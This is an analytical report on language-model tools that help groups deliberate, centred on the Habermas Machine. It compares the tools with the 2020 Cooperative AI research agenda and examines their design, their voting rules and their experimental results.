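# AI that helps people deliberate and negotiate, measured against the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda

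## What the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda wanted AI to do for human cooperation

Cooperative AI is a field of AI research that aims to help people, machines and organizations work together for mutual benefit. A group of researchers named the field and set out its research agenda in 2020. Several teams have since used large language models, programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, to build tools that directly address cooperation among people. Some draft a statement that a divided group might endorse. Others advise people during a political conversation or propose a settlement to the parties in a dispute. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements for small groups from their members' written opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), who built it, reported in *Science* that participants preferred its statements to those of human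 mediators.

How much that result matters depends on what one wanted AI to do for human cooperation, since a group can like a well-written paragraph without being any closer to settling anything.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave an early and wide-ranging answer in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and dated it 15 December 2020. It has eight authors: Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Dafoe was at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and the other seven had posts at DeepMind.

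### The cooperation problem and the four capabilities

The 2020 agenda defines a cooperation problem as a situation in which the parties could all be better off by acting jointly but find it hard to do so. The parties may be people, machines, firms or states. The definition takes their fundamental preferences as given and leaves the question of how to give a machine the right goals to the neighbouring field of AI alignment. Taking preferences as given fits deliberation a little awkwardly, because people deliberate partly to change their minds. Tessler and colleagues, for example, report as a finding that participants' views converged. This is compatible with the definition if participants' opinions about a policy changed while their deeper values did not, but the 2020 paper does not discuss the case.

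In the 2020 agenda, the most important feature of a cooperation problem is how far the parties' interests agree. The extremes are problems where any gain for one party is a gain for all, and problems where it is always a loss for another, which makes cooperation impossible. Most of life falls in between, in situations of mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues thought that machine-learning research focused too much on pure conflict. Its famous victories, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in games of that kind. Using keywords as a rough proxy, they estimated that around 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' citations on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflict, against 2 percent for economics papers.

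The 2020 agenda sorts the skills that cooperation requires under four headings and illustrates them with human cooperation on pandemic preparedness. *Understanding* is the ability to predict what others will do and to grasp the beliefs and preferences behind it. Governments need it to agree on a fair division of costs when expected harm and ability to pay differ between countries. *Communication* is the exchange of information, including information that someone would rather hide, such as news of an outbreak. *Commitment* is the ability to make promises that others can believe. A country may sincerely agree to share medical supplies and then keep them when the crisis comes. *Institutions* are the rules, norms and organizations that make the other three easier.

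Readers thinking about discussion tools might give commitment too little attention. The paper draws on work in political science which holds that cooperation between rational parties fails either because they lack information or because they cannot bind themselves. A tool that works only on what people know and say about each other can fix the first problem but not the second.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the *individual perspective* from the *planner perspective*. The individual perspective aims to help one party reach its goals among others, as an AI system does when it coaches one side before a negotiation. The planner perspective aims at the welfare of a whole population and works through policies, institutions and mediators. A system that proposes a text to everyone at once takes this perspective. Dafoe and colleagues add that a competent planner has to understand the individuals,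 at least well enough to know how to intervene, which is why a model of each person is needed.

### The passages on cooperation among people

Most of the paper is about artificial agents. Its passages on how AI could help humans cooperate are scattered and mostly short.

The agenda's introduction lists language translation, human-computer interfaces, social and political platforms, reputation systems and algorithms for group decision-making as tools. It later discusses translation in more detail than the others. Dafoe and colleagues expected better machine translation to let people communicate without learning each other's languages, which might increase international trade and productivity. They also suggested, in one sentence of the discussion of understanding, that trusted AI advisors could help people see the consequences of their actions.

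The agenda comes closest to the present tools in its discussion of communication under mixed motives. When interests conflict, a party may gain by lying about what it wants, and the others know this. Economists study procedures that remove the temptation by making truth-telling each participant's best strategy, a property called *incentive compatibility*. Dafoe and colleagues write that AI could help devise new procedures with this property, and that it could act as a "trustworthy mediator". They give the mediator only half a sentence, and do not say what it would do, whom it would answer to or how anyone would know that it deserved trust. Their supporting examples are about automated design of auctions, voting and matching procedures, where participants submit bids or rankings and do not talk to each other. The agenda mentions mediation in a few other places, including a list of advances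 that might favour honesty over deception, but always in passing.

The agenda's paragraph on negotiation is mostly about automated negotiation, in which software agents exchange offers under a fixed protocol, in a formal language precise enough for a computer to search the possible deals. Helping two people negotiate is a different task, because a mediator has to infer from ordinary, vague and partly tactical speech what each side could accept. The formal systems didn't have to do this because they started with preferences in machine-readable form.

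In the boldest proposal, people would state what they want from an institution, such as a voting system, and an AI system would design it. Dafoe and colleagues cite Polis, an online platform where members of the public submit opinions in their own words, as an example of collecting richer information than a ballot can carry. They also worry that a machine-designed procedure might produce better results than simple majority voting but be much harder to understand, when part of the appeal of voting may be that anyone can see how it works. This concern applies to every AI system that combines opinions.

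None of these passages gives a measure of success, a baseline or a date. That is normal for a paper meant to start a field, and its conclusion lists agreement on achievable goals among the things the field still needed. But it means the agenda set no target for human cooperation that a later tool could reach or miss, so any judgement has to begin by reconstructing one.

### Two meanings of "common ground"

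"Common ground" means different things in the 2020 paper and in the work on the Habermas Machine. For Dafoe and colleagues, it is the background knowledge that people must share before a message can mean anything to them, such as a vocabulary, an understanding of the physical world, and a set of conventions. Their example is scuba divers, who need a small set of hand signs with exact meanings. When they write that AI is helping humans find common ground, they are referring to translation.

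Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) use "common ground" to mean agreement in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Their system, the forerunner of the Habermas Machine, wrote statements that people with different opinions would be likely to endorse, which they describe as helping people find common ground. In the later Habermas Machine work, the phrase means both shared information and a position that a group can endorse.

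People can easily have common ground in one sense without having it in the other. Two neighbours quarrelling over a fence would have it in the first sense if they had a perfect interpreter, but they could still disagree as much as before. A committee may unanimously endorse the sentence "charges should be reasonable" while each member has a different figure in mind. Its members then have common ground in the second sense, but only because they lack it in the first. The use of the phrase in both literatures is therefore poor evidence that the later tools do what the 2020 paper called for.

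### From the paper to a foundation

In May 2021 Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, joined by Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, took the argument to a wider audience in a *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*. They called on scientists to rethink AI as deeply social. According to a summary from Larson's university, the University of Waterloo (*Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, 2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence, the ability to promote mutually beneficial joint action, was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI and would need its own research on cooperative games, norms and social tools.

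Rohin Shah had doubts about the comment's method at the time. In *Alignment Newsletter*, he reported that it favoured training many artificial agents together by trial and error to give AI systems general cooperative skill. He thought it might work better to fine-tune a large language model, that is, train it further, on human judgments of what is cooperative. Shah was writing about the skills of AI agents, not about mediators, but DeepMind's consensus researchers described much the same approach the following year, using a language model fine-tuned with human ratings. Of the three kinds of cooperation Shah found in the comment, he felt best about AI promoting cooperation between others, including humans. His example of cooperation between humans was again machine translation.

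The field also gained a funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment behind it and Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield and Horvitz among its trustees. The foundation defines cooperative intelligence as the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines or organizations, and adds that defining these skills fully will take further research. In its 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin presented what they described as early-stage work on defining and measuring the concept. Part of their difficulty was that the same abilities can be used for harm, since understanding people well makes it easier to deceive them, and anyone who can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat.

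The Foundation's funding criteria are more specific. Its funding area *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* covers tools for collective decisions among people with conflicting interests, for negotiation and conflict resolution, and for the design of institutions. The Foundation asks for work on high-stakes problems, such as climate change or armed conflict, and suggests comparing results with what people achieve unaided. The strictest condition is that the AI system must directly address the mixed motives in the problem. The Foundation says that many applications in this area fall outside its scope, and it lists text summarization among the uses of machine learning that mostly do not qualify.

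The Cooperative AI Foundation wants systems that help people with opposed interests find a deal, rather than ones that only summarize their opinions, however well. This distinction is important for judging current tools, but it can be hard to see from outside, because both kinds of system take in several people's words and return a page of prose.

The Foundation has stated human cooperation as an aim but has not made it a main focus of its spending. *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave decision-making tools that scale to vast populations as an example of socially beneficial work, but reserved high priority for understanding and evaluating the cooperative abilities of AI systems. None of the twelve grants on the list that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) last updated in December 2024 centres on a tool for deliberation among people, though the list may omit recent awards. The nearest is a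 Harvard project on combining the preferences of many stakeholders into one policy for an AI system. The Foundation's largest recent call, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), has four priority areas, all about the safety of AI agents that interact with each other.

### Whether the tools descend from the agenda

The ideas of 2020 may have produced the best-known tools even if the Foundation did not pay for them. Personal connections, all in or around one company, link the 2020 work to the Habermas Machine study. The study's full author list, reproduced in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, includes Tantum Collins, an author of the 2020 paper, and David Parkes, who in December 2020 signed a parallel call for research, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020). Dafoe and colleagues thank two others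 on the list, Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield, for comments on the 2020 agenda.

The builders describe different origins for their work. Bakker and colleagues place their 2022 system in three lines of research: aligning language models with human preferences, summarization, and technology for collective reasoning and democratic deliberation. They started from the complaint that language-model training treated everyone's preferences as the same. They call consensus a prerequisite for cooperation, but they don't frame the problem in terms of game theory or commitment. Their paper already contained the basic design of the Habermas Machine, and neither Collins nor Parkes is an author of it. In The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), Summerfield traced the idea behind the machine to political science. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler,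 Bakker and colleagues, 2026) discusses the system in terms of a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, in which broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality conflict with one another.

On this evidence, the tools came mainly out of language-model research and democratic theory, in a setting where people knew the Cooperative AI agenda well. Collins's name is on both papers, so ideas could have passed from one to the other, but that doesn't show that they did. It would be unfair to treat the Habermas Machine as a failed attempt at the 2020 programme, because its builders had a different aim. If it nonetheless turns out to have cooperative intelligence, the prediction in *Nature* that such intelligence would not come as a by-product of other AI research looks doubtful.

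### Five questions and a rival explanation

The rival explanation for the success of these tools is the *summarization hypothesis*, which holds that they succeed only because they restate clearly and politely what people wrote. The way people describe the technology gives this hypothesis some support. The Naked Scientists introduced the Habermas Machine as a tool that summarizes a group's collective opinion more effectively than humans can. Tessler and colleagues report that when participants preferred the machine's statements, they rated them more informative, clear and unbiased, which are the virtues of a good summary.

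Bakker and colleagues anticipated the objection by distinguishing a summary, which is right or wrong by the standard of its source, from a consensus statement, which succeeds if the particular people concerned approve of it. This is a real difference in what the designers trained the system to do, but not necessarily in what it writes, since the statement that wins the most approval may often just be the best summary.

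The tools can still be useful under this hypothesis. Some cooperation problems persist only because people misread each other, and a good summary could be enough to solve them. The Foundation defines cooperative intelligence loosely enough that even a summarizer would have one of the relevant skills if it helped people cooperate. A useful test therefore has to require more than satisfied users. The 2020 paper contains no such test, so the five questions below are an editorial reconstruction from its text and the Foundation's rules, and another reader might choose different ones.

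1. Does the tool model each person? Understanding, in the 2020 sense, includes predicting how someone will react to a proposal that they have not yet seen. A summarizer needs only the pooled text. If the summarization hypothesis is right, removing the part of a system that predicts individual reactions should cost it little. It is not enough to show that the statement changes when one person's opinion goes missing, because a summary of four opinions also differs from a summary of five.

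2. Does it find options that nobody stated? Dafoe and colleagues regard reaching a new cooperative arrangement as harder than keeping up an old one, because the parties have to imagine something that they have no experience of. The hypothesis predicts that every substantive element of a statement will trace back to somebody's submission. Language models do add material by accident, so a stray new idea proves little. An added option that the parties come to prefer to everything they brought with them would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

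3. Does it withstand strategic misreporting? A summarizer takes what people write at face value, so a participant who exaggerates should pull the result in their own direction. Failure here would fit the hypothesis without proving it. Liars fool human mediators too, and the 2020 paper itself points to mathematical results that limit what any procedure can achieve against self-interested participants.

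4. Does it lead to agreements that people keep? The hypothesis predicts endorsement on the day and no change in behaviour beyond what the parties would have done anyway. Many of the existing tools never face this question. A group statement, a short text written in the hope that all members will endorse it, may say that the government should raise a tax, but it asks nothing further of the people who endorse it.

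5. Does it work across different problems? Dafoe and colleagues contrast a narrow cooperative intelligence, which breaks down when circumstances change, with a general kind that can handle personal disputes, cross-border pollution and arms control. What counts here is the structure of the problem more than its topic. A summarizer should cope equally well with speed limits and sugar taxes, provided that the people involved disagree mainly because they have not understood one another. It should stop helping when they understand each other perfectly and want incompatible things.

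## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine takes a written opinion from each member of a group and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the machine returns the one that would win a vote based on those rankings. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues call this caucus mediation, because the machine deals with each member in private before it proposes anything to the whole group. The design doesn't settle whether the result is more than a good summary, but it narrows down which steps could make it more than one.

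### One round for a group of five

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the study. Before the discussion starts, each person rates how strongly they agree with a one-sentence version of the proposal. The round then goes as follows.

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually a position with some reasons for it. The average was 65 words.
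2. The machine produces several candidate statements from the five opinions. Members rate how strongly they endorse each candidate and how good its argument is, and then rank them all.
3. A social choice rule, the Schulze method, combines the five rankings and picks a winner.
4. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The machine produces revised candidates from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. Members rate and rank these too, and the same rule picks a revised winner.
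6. Each member chooses between the initial winner and the revised one, and answers a short survey about whether their views have changed.

This takes about 15 minutes, and a session of roughly an hour covers three questions. At the end, participants rate the original proposals again so the researchers can see whether the group has moved closer together. Participants know that an algorithm wrote the statements. They never read each other's opinions or critiques, so they learn about one another in the session only through the statements.

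*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes voting on two levels. The machine writes 16 drafts, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the draft that wins a vote based on those predicted rankings. It does this four times, and the members then rank the four winning drafts themselves. Members therefore see only four of the 64 drafts.

### The model that writes and the model that predicts

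The machine consists of two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. One, the generative model, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It uses the question and everyone's opinions to write a draft group statement.

Tessler and colleagues trained the generative model on group statements that participants had rated as high in quality, so it was in effect learning from the best of its own earlier output. They collected opinions and group statements from 2,473 participants, who had discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. According to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplementary materials, the team did this three times with new participants, and a statement needed an average rating above 5 on a seven-point quality scale to get into the training set.

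The generative model was trained on statements that people thought were well written and well argued, not necessarily ones they agreed with. Bakker and colleagues had made the same choice in 2022 because they wanted the drafts to take a range of positions, so that a later step could find the most acceptable one. This training does not directly reward the model for winning over a particular dissenter. By itself, the model is fairly close to the skilled summarizer that the summarization hypothesis describes.

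The personalized reward model estimates how much one member would agree with a draft. It is a much smaller Chinchilla model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and it outputs the estimate as a single number, written r below, instead of text. Its input is the question, the member's opinion (with that member's critique, in the second pass) and the draft.

To train it, the team took participants' real rankings and broke them into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements yields six choices between two. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a person prefers statement X to statement Y as

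P(X over Y) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

Two statements with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring statement a 73 percent probability of being chosen, and a three-point lead gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

For a group of five and 16 drafts, the reward model computes 80 scores. The machine sorts these into a predicted ranking of the drafts for each member, ignoring how far apart the scores are. It then combines the five rankings using the Schulze method, weighting each member equally.

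The predictions are "personalized" only in a limited sense. All participants share one reward model, and only the paragraph in its input makes a prediction personal. Two members who wrote the same paragraph would get the same predicted ranking. The inputs that Tessler and colleagues list for the second pass also omit the members' real rankings from the first vote. Still, the model does make a prediction for each member, as the first of the five test questions requires.

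Counting every predicted vote equally doesn't guarantee equal treatment if the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the model might misinterpret people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. The final statement would then favour the views of more articulate members.

### What the voting rule does

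Suppose the machine has written only three drafts, A, B and C. Three members rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank C first, B second and A third.

The Schulze method starts by comparing the drafts in pairs, and it selects any draft that beats every other. Here A wins because it beats both B and C by three votes to two. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

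A rule that protects the worst-off member would instead pick B, because nobody ranks B lower than second, while A and C are each somebody's last choice. If a group statement is meant to be one that everyone can endorse, B seems the better choice. It is therefore a little surprising that a machine for finding common ground uses a rule under which three people out of five can always get their shared favourite.

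The designers use it mainly because a language model that writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions will often produce near-copies, which can split the vote. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues says that the system removed only exact duplicates. If the model writes A twice, in slightly different words, as A1 and A2, two of the three members who liked A might prefer A1 and the third A2, while the other two members still put both copies at the bottom. The first-choice votes would then be 2 for A1, 1 for A2 and 2 for C, so a simple count of first choices, which A would have won by three to two, would end in a tie. With a third copy, and one supporter for each, C would win outright.

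Under the Schulze method, the extra copy doesn't change which side wins, a property called *independence of clones*. A1 and A2 each still beat B and C by three votes to two, so the winner is whichever copy beats the other. The two members who dislike both copies may decide which one that is.

Chooi and colleagues doubt that independence of clones is the right property for finding common ground. It covers only exact clones, meaning statements that every member ranks next to each other. If one member ranks B between A1 and A2, the guarantee no longer applies, and this will often happen with real paraphrases. They also object to the property's effect when it does apply. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The 99 then count as one statement, so a slight majority that prefers the insulting statement can get it chosen.

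Their alternative gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. In the example, the two members who dislike A are 40 percent of the group, so they can block a statement if they agree that more than 60 percent of the candidates are better. They can block A because they both prefer B and C, which are two thirds of the candidates. The other three can block C in the same way, which leaves B. But copies matter again under this rule. If the model writes A twice, B and C are only half of the candidates, and the two members can no longer block either version of A. Chooi and colleagues accept this because they use the mix of statements that a model tends to write to measure how much influence each part of a group deserves, so someone has to choose that mix with care.

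### Why the 2022 system compared scores and the later one does not

Bakker and colleagues' 2022 system had the same two parts but no critique stage. A fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidates from three to five opinions, and a reward model estimated how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The team ran two rounds of collecting ratings and retraining. In each round, it deliberately left some opinions out of the input, which added ratings from dissatisfied readers to the reward model's training data and later served as a test.

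The important difference is in how the system chose a winner. It put the participants' predicted scores into a *social welfare function*, a formula from economics that turns individual satisfaction into one number for the group. If u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n members, the formula is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the formula dislikes inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. As α rises, low scores count for more. At the far end, where α is infinite, only the lowest score counts, and the rule is called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by their effect on the worst-off. (At α = 1 the formula as written breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

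With some invented scores on a scale from 1 to 7, the five members from the earlier example might look like this.

| Statement | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule picks A and the Rawlsian rule picks B. For rules between these two, the result depends on α. At α = 3, A still scores higher than B, 4.2 to 4.0, but by α = 4, A's score has fallen to 3.9 and B wins. Bakker and colleagues varied α at random during training so that the system could apply any of these ideas of fairness, but in their tests the choice of α did not reliably change how participants rated the statements.

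All of this assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues say they made this assumption for simplicity. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable and add that it may favour people who overstate how much they like or dislike something. In the table, if the two members who favour C lower A from 3 to 1 and raise B from 4 to 6, the averages become 4.6 for A and 4.8 for B, and B wins. Their order of preference is still C, B, A, so the result would not change in a system that counts only rankings. In practice, members write prose and a model supplies the numbers, but emphatic prose could have the same effect.

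Rankings are safer in this respect, but they still allow other kinds of strategic voting, and they discard information that can matter for cooperation. A ranking alone doesn't show whether the two members find A nearly as good as B or completely unacceptable. Many bargains work because each side gives way on what it cares about less. A machine that doesn't measure how much people care is poorly suited to finding these bargains, unless the members happen to explain it in their opinions and the generative model uses that information.

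### From three opinions to one statement

Bakker and colleagues published a randomly chosen example from the 2022 system, on whether to lower speed limits. One participant was content with the higher limits but wanted to reduce and better enforce some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits in general, to cut pollution, fuel use, tyre particles and deaths. A third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions around schools and parks.

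The system wrote that the current speed limits are appropriate. Its statement also included calls for stricter enforcement, especially in areas with many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for more public education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel use and pollution.

Most of the statement comes straight from the opinions, but the call for education does not. The second participant had given pollution and fuel use as reasons for lower limits. The statement leaves the limits where they are and makes pollution and fuel use topics for a campaign. That participant loses on the limits but can still recognize their concerns in the text. The statement also drops the demand for a reduction in built-up areas. The result could be a deft compromise or a summary that blurs the disagreement, and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

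The Habermas Machine sometimes adds something more substantial. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. Both ideas are familiar from public debate, so a language model could easily have supplied them from its general training, without searching for an option that would suit these participants.

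### What the machine does not do

Human mediators can ask a party in private why it makes a demand, or what it would accept in exchange for dropping it. The Habermas Machine collects only an opinion and a critique from each member, with no follow-up questions. If a member would gladly accept a later start date but doesn't think to mention it, a draft could propose one only by chance. Beyond these responses, the machine has only general knowledge from its training text, which doesn't cover the members' circumstances or what they would do if the talks failed.

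Tessler and colleagues also say that the machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. If several members share a false belief, the statement may repeat it, and their approval will not reveal the mistake. The researchers addressed some of these problems by screening the questions. A language model generated 10,000, and the researchers kept about 5,500 after reviewing them for safety, clarity and the likelihood of varied opinions. The machine also doesn't share out speaking time or otherwise manage a conversation, because the process doesn't include one.

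In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues leave gathering opinions and running live discussion to other systems or to people. They suggest that a later version of the machine could prompt a member for more detail when the reward model's prediction is uncertain, or show members the predictions so they could correct them. Either change would bring the machine closer to what mediators do in a caucus.

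### Later designs with prompted models

The 2026 paper notes that one could build a Habermas Machine with the same structure from ordinary chatbots, rather than specially trained models, by giving each a written instruction, or prompt, for its part. This takes far less work because nobody has to collect thousands of rankings first. There is some evidence that prompting works less well than training. In the 2024 study, the small fine-tuned reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that the team had only prompted. But newer models have since overtaken Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the gap may not have lasted.

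*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that replaces the reward model with a prompted agent for each user. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and writes an opinion for them. It can also write candidate statements, and it ranks everyone's candidates. The Schulze method picks the winner, which can change whenever someone joins or edits an entry. Michiel Bakker and Lewis Hammond co-wrote the paper. Hammond is at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gives this design a more direct link to the field of cooperative AI than the original machine had.

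Habermolt's agents ask questions only if the user takes part. They can also join a discussion without consulting the user and write an opinion from their notes. These opinions resemble one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues had only 33 interview-based opinions to compare, and they treat similarity as an imperfect sign of misrepresentation. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent prompted to stand in for a person may fill gaps in its knowledge of them with the model's own tendencies, in which case its votes would partly reflect the model too.

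Other designs keep less of the Habermas Machine. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a language model proposes statements about legislative projects, AI agents standing in for lawmakers rate them, and the statement with the highest average rating wins. The model then uses the feedback to write new statements for the next round. The lawmakers' positions stay fixed throughout, so only the wording of the compromise changes. Choosing by average rating also brings back the comparison of how strongly different participants favor a statement, which the Habermas Machine's designers had given up.

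*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used a version of the machine built on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, as a baseline and varied the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50. Adding candidates did not clearly improve the results. On an automatic score in which lower is better, the version with one candidate, and therefore no election, got 15.54 and the version with 50 got 15.55. The score measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and no participant rated these statements, so the result is weak evidence about the original machine, which has a specially trained reward model. It does suggest that writing more drafts and holding an election among them is not enough if the predicted votes are poor.

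## What the Habermas Machine experiments found

In 2023, Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on groups of UK residents in seven experiments. They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance and later published the data, which left them little room to select favorable results. The machine did well, but its margins were smaller than its reputation might suggest.

Of the study's 5,734 participants, only 200, about 3.5 percent, belonged to a sample chosen to match the UK population. Most of the others came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and the total includes the people who supplied the training data. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, wrongly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample of UK residents. The experiment comparing the machine with human mediators involved 439 people, although the wording of the abstract in *Science* suggests that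 all 5,734 took part in it.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators learned how to write an effective group statement, and bonuses for statements the group preferred could raise their pay by up to about half. In each round, the other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine.

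Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. A statistical model that allows for repeated judgments by the same people estimates the machine's chance of winning a comparison at 57.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 53.5 to 61.4. Because the same person could prefer the machine on one question and the human on the next, the result doesn't mean that 56 percent of participants would rather have a machine as their mediator.

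Members also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those written by a randomly chosen amateur (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their arguments more highly (1.54), but the differences were modest. If a human-written statement had an even chance of reaching some level of endorsement, say "agree" or better, the machine's would have about a 58 percent chance. The equivalent figure for quality is about 61 percent.

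Part of the machine's lead may come from the length of its statements. They averaged 126 words and the humans' averaged 105, although the team had tried in several pilot tests to get people to write more. Length affected rankings, endorsement and quality ratings. Tessler and colleagues report that members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when the analysis controlled for length. They make no such claim about the rankings that produced the 56 percent.

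The team also asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical. They also thought its statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The evidence is strongest for clarity and informativeness. Because the raters judged nine qualities, a few small differences could easily arise by chance, and the other results would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for this.

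The same raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing. This conflicts with the one-page summary published with the article, which says that outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for perceived fairness. Sharoff repeats the claim. The detailed results support a narrower claim, that the machine wrote more clearly than the amateurs and that the raters judged it about as fair.

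The experiment can't show how the machine compares with a professional mediator, who would ask participants questions in private. The design didn't allow this. It also had no critique round, and the human mediators had to write a statement from the others' short opinions. The machine could choose the best of its drafts by predicted votes, while each human submitted one statement. The experiment mostly compared skill at writing up a handful of paragraphs, which a language model should do well if the summarization hypothesis is right.

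Participants' beliefs about the machine may also have influenced their ratings, a concern Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short account by the research group MINT, they argue that trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, which could make the system seem more objective than it is. This concern is reasonable for the experiments in which participants rated only the machine's statements and knew that an algorithm had written them. Such beliefs could explain the machine's lead over human mediators only if participants could tell which statements the machine had written.

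Tessler and colleagues see more promise in the machine's speed and scale than in its ability to outperform human mediators. The machine needs seconds where the human mediators needed several minutes, and a newer language model could take in a thousand opinions at once. The experiments support the claim about speed but provide little evidence about scale, because no group had more than five people giving opinions. A 126-word statement can mention the main concern of everyone in a group of five. With a thousand people, a statement of that length would have to leave out most people's concerns, and members might be much less willing to endorse it.

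### Whether groups became less divided

To measure changes of opinion, the team had members rate a one-sentence position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after each session. The seven-point scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Group agreement* is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of members who agree and disagree. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

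The main results come from three cohorts totaling 1,692 people in 349 groups, and each group discussed three questions. Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. The share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first cohort, with similar increases in the other two.

If one member of the minority changes sides in a group split three to two, the split becomes four to one and the score rises by 40 points. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one such change in every five discussions, after subtracting any changes in the other direction. That is a real effect for about 15 minutes of writing and rating per question, but most people stayed on the side where they started.

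The measure records which side people are on, but not how strongly they feel. Moving from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" changes the score as much as going from committed opponent to committed supporter. A shift from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" doesn't change it at all, although it might matter more in a negotiation. A group can also score 100 while its members want different things.

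Groups moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The side that began with more support gained members in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, depending on the cohort, and the smaller side gained in 20 to 26 percent. To test whether this was because members saw more statements that favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place statements and opinions on a scale from disagreement to agreement. They found no sign that groups shown more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. However, the scale accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in how participants had rated their own positions, so the analysis could have missed a weak effect.

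The changes participants reported in their own views were more modest than those in the group scores. In surveys after each discussion, they reported no change in 60.3 percent of cases, a move closer to the group in 30.1 percent, and some other change in 4.6 percent. Yet when asked what best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion in 66.6 percent of cases.

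If both percentages cover the same responses, then in at least 27 percent of them a participant reported no change of view but still thought the group statement expressed that view better than their own paragraph had. A good summary could have this effect by putting what the person already believed into better words. So could a statement that added qualifications the person accepted at once and didn't count as a change of mind. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither requires the machine to have found a new compromise.

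Tessler and colleagues favour a stronger interpretation, that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. They point out that members who endorsed the final statement more strongly ended up closer to the positions the rest of the group had held at the start. The association was clear, but it could have other explanations. A person who is already coming round to the group's view will also tend to like a statement that expresses it, and some people may be more inclined than others both to endorse statements and to move towards the group.

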